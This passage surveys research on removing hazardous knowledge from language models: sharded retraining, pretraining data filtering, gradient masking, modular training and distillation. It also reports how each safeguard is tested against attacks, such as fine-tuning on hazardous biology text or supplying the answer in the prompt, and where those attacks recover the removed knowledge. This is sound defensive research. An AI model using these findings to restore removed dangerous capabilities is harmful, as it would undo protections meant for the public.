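*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by a vote. A record affects only the model for its shard, so deleting it means retraining only that model.

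If a million records are split into ten shards, deleting one requires retraining on 99,999 records instead of 999,999, about a tenth as many. With slicing, the developer also trains on each shard's data in stages and stores the weights before every stage, so retraining can restart from the last weights saved before the record was used. For one request to delete a record at a random position, this makes retraining at most another 1.5 times faster on average.

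The saving shrinks as requests reach more shards. If $K$ requests fall at random on $S$ shards and the developer handles them together, the expected share of shards to retrain is

$$1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^K.$$

With ten shards, this is 65% for ten requests and 96% for 30. Handling each request as it arrives doesn't help, because ten retrainings on a tenth of the data take as much compute as one full run. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage over retraining the whole model once per batch disappears at about three requests per shard. They argue that real requests are rare, about one record in a million, but the formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With a billion records, one in a million is 1,000 requests, and 20 shards lose their advantage after about 60 requests.

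Accuracy falls because each model learns from less data. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so with 20 shards each model sees about 64. In a test with 20 shards and 50 slices, handling eight deletions from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. Starting every model from a network already trained on public images reduced such losses, but SISA can't delete anything from that shared network. Voting can also lose rare facts, because if a fact appears in a single document, only one of the ten models can learn it and the other nine may outvote it.

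SISA avoids all three difficulties when the developer needs to remove a listed record. A lookup finds the right shard, and retraining the affected model gives exactly what sharded training without the record would have given, so no trace of the record stays hidden in the weights. SISA helps very little with removing a concept. If the fifty documents with the bridge's opening date fall at random into ten shards, there is a 95% chance that every shard gets at least one. The developer then has to find all fifty documents and retrain everything. A language model built this way would also need ten networks to process every token. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to remove whole classes from image classifiers.

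Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting records that are likely to be deleted into the same shards. A developer could do the same with data on a dangerous subject, but someone would first have to sort the training data by subject, and then it would be simpler to leave the dangerous data out of training.

### Leaving the dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to biological threats in the training data and some without. Their filter first searched for terms that a language model had extracted from WMDP's biology forget set. There were about 6,000 terms and over 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's blog post about the project. A small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples then determined which documents with at least two of the terms to remove.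 Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. A model with no hazardous knowledge can therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing, and an unlearning method that lowers the score to 25% may have disrupted the model's use of such shortcuts as well as its knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that doesn't show the model the list of options and instead compares the probabilities it gives to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

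General abilities did not appear to decline. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their MMLU scores because these subjects overlap with WMDP. Damage to knowledge closely related to what was targeted for removal would be easiest to see in those subjects, so the scores give little evidence about whether that related knowledge was preserved.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods compared could withstand. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's representations of harmful text, quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models didn't change. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. They expect getting good training data to be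 harder than running more steps, since WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues had warned. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

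Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the margin above guessing, and scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly. Because the unfiltered model's WMDP score was already low, the result is a weak guide to what filtering would do to a stronger model. The paper leaves the question of fine-tuning to later work.

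The experiment is more informative about how to define the target. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful text. On artificial test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules did best, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came a close second. They used the smaller model for the full corpus because it was cheaper to run. When they added Claude as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect this happened because real documents differ from the artificial ones, and because labelled examples convey what counts as harmful better than a prompt does. The final filter gives each document a score, and the developer picks a cut-off. A stricter cut-off mainly puts ordinary chemistry and biology at risk.

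Filtering prevents hidden remnants of the material it catches, but it doesn't define what should be removed. O'Brien and colleagues say they took WMDP as their target and did not try to settle where the boundary should be. Filtering also relies on judging each document's content instead of tracing a capability to the documents that produced it. This may work for hazardous facts stated in recognisable texts, but it would miss the number sequences in subliminal learning, and it can't single out a skill that models learn from ordinary programming tutorials.

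Filtering also works less well for tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the data, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require any particular documents. If they are right, the success with biology won't carry over to behaviours like deception.

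Filtering data only in the later stages of training leaves in place what the model learned earlier, as may have happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a filter removes too much or too little, correcting it takes another training run.

### Giving the knowledge its own weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the model train on the dangerous text but limits which weights that text can update. The developer specifies where gradients may flow for each example, so that one region of the network learns the dangerous knowledge. Deleting that region after training should delete the knowledge.

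Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into a small reserved group $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, and treats the training examples in three ways:

- For text labelled as the target, the model runs normally, but only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ changes.
- For some of the text labelled as harmless, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ is set to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the other weights learn to manage without it.
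- For everything else, training proceeds as usual and can change all the weights.

At the end, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero for good.

The third group will contain some dangerous text that nobody recognised. Labelling is a serious problem for filters. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is a target. Any document a filter misses stays in the training data, and the model learns from it as usual. With gradient masking, the missed text mostly changes the reserved weights, because these have already specialised in similar text, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

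Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the target for removal. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, but this model was the largest they tested.

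They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. (Wybitul and colleagues later used the same technique to build their six models.) At any level of general performance, gradient masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either of two filters did. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much fine-tuning on biology each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

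| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Gradient masking needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance, so its model was slightly worse overall. That weakness may explain the method's small lead over the biology filter. When Shilov and colleagues compared the model with a filtered one that had the same general performance, the two models recovered at a similar pace in the later stages.

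Absorption has a large advantage over untraining because it reduces the need for a complete list of examples. But the developer doesn't fully control what else is removed along with the target. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's activations. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also strongly aligned with that dimension. A developer would therefore have trouble removing California while keeping Oregon. Similarly, a developer removing dangerous biology can't tell from the labels alone how much ordinary virology ends up in the reserved weights.

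### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to five billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A company could turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

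The effect of removing a module is measured by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means that nothing is missing. In a test on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, the topics the model was meant to keep scored 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with separate filtered models. Stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

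This is a close match, but 0.61 is still far from zero. A model that has never seen a story about a deadline still learns most of the relevant ability from other stories. Matching a filtered model meets the definition of concept removal, but the model may keep much of the ability that caused the concern.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to five billion parameters. Both methods removed relatively more of the target knowledge in larger models while losing little other knowledge, which is encouraging for using GRAM on the most capable models. When labels were incomplete, GRAM removed far more than filtering. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge.

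GRAM doesn't fully isolate the subjects, either. In the experiment with virology and the other real subjects, the general weights also learned from about half of the specialised batches. The developer can raise this share to make the model more competent at a subject, but more knowledge of it then remains after the module is removed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. The developer also has to choose the subjects before training, and can't later switch off one that has no module.

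### Copying the answers into a new network

Distillation lets a developer wait until a model is trained to choose the target. A "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first make a finished model unlearn the target, then use it as the teacher for a student that starts from random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has little from which to learn knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never appears in those outputs.

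One of their experiments separates what a model outputs from what its weights contain. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a randomly initialized one, to match the reference's outputs in both languages. Both did so almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it much faster, while the randomly initialized one was about as slow as the reference.

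This is a problem for any test of unlearning that compares only outputs. The formerly bilingual student would do very well on a measure like FADE, although its weights still held something that made Korean easy to recover. That ease of recovery also suggests that better forget losses won't be enough if they only change what a finished model outputs.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. With $\theta$ for its weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

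$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a new random network. More damage made the target harder to relearn but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It therefore requires much less labelling than filtering, but still far more compute than ordinary unlearning methods.

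Lee and colleagues got less impressive results when they applied the method to a realistic target, the existing two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. WMDP knowledge became harder to recover, but MMLU performance fell by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The researchers suspect they did too little repair, since they trained on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

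Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes. In a test that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for another method, and the student distilled from it was less resistant to relearning. So the first unlearning step still has to remove the right knowledge without damaging the rest. Once the teacher's outputs are right, distillation can keep its hidden knowledge from passing to the student. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning beforehand would add little to their costs.

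### What developers do in practice

Filtering is the only one of these approaches that major developers are known to have adopted. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had publicly mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. It says its current safeguards are training models to refuse harmful requests and screening inputs and outputs with classifiers.

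In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for models with public weights. Attackers can still fine-tune such a model on the missing material or include that material in a prompt, and O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. A lasting solution would have to keep a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it in a prompt, and O'Brien thinks this needs new science rather than scaling up known techniques.
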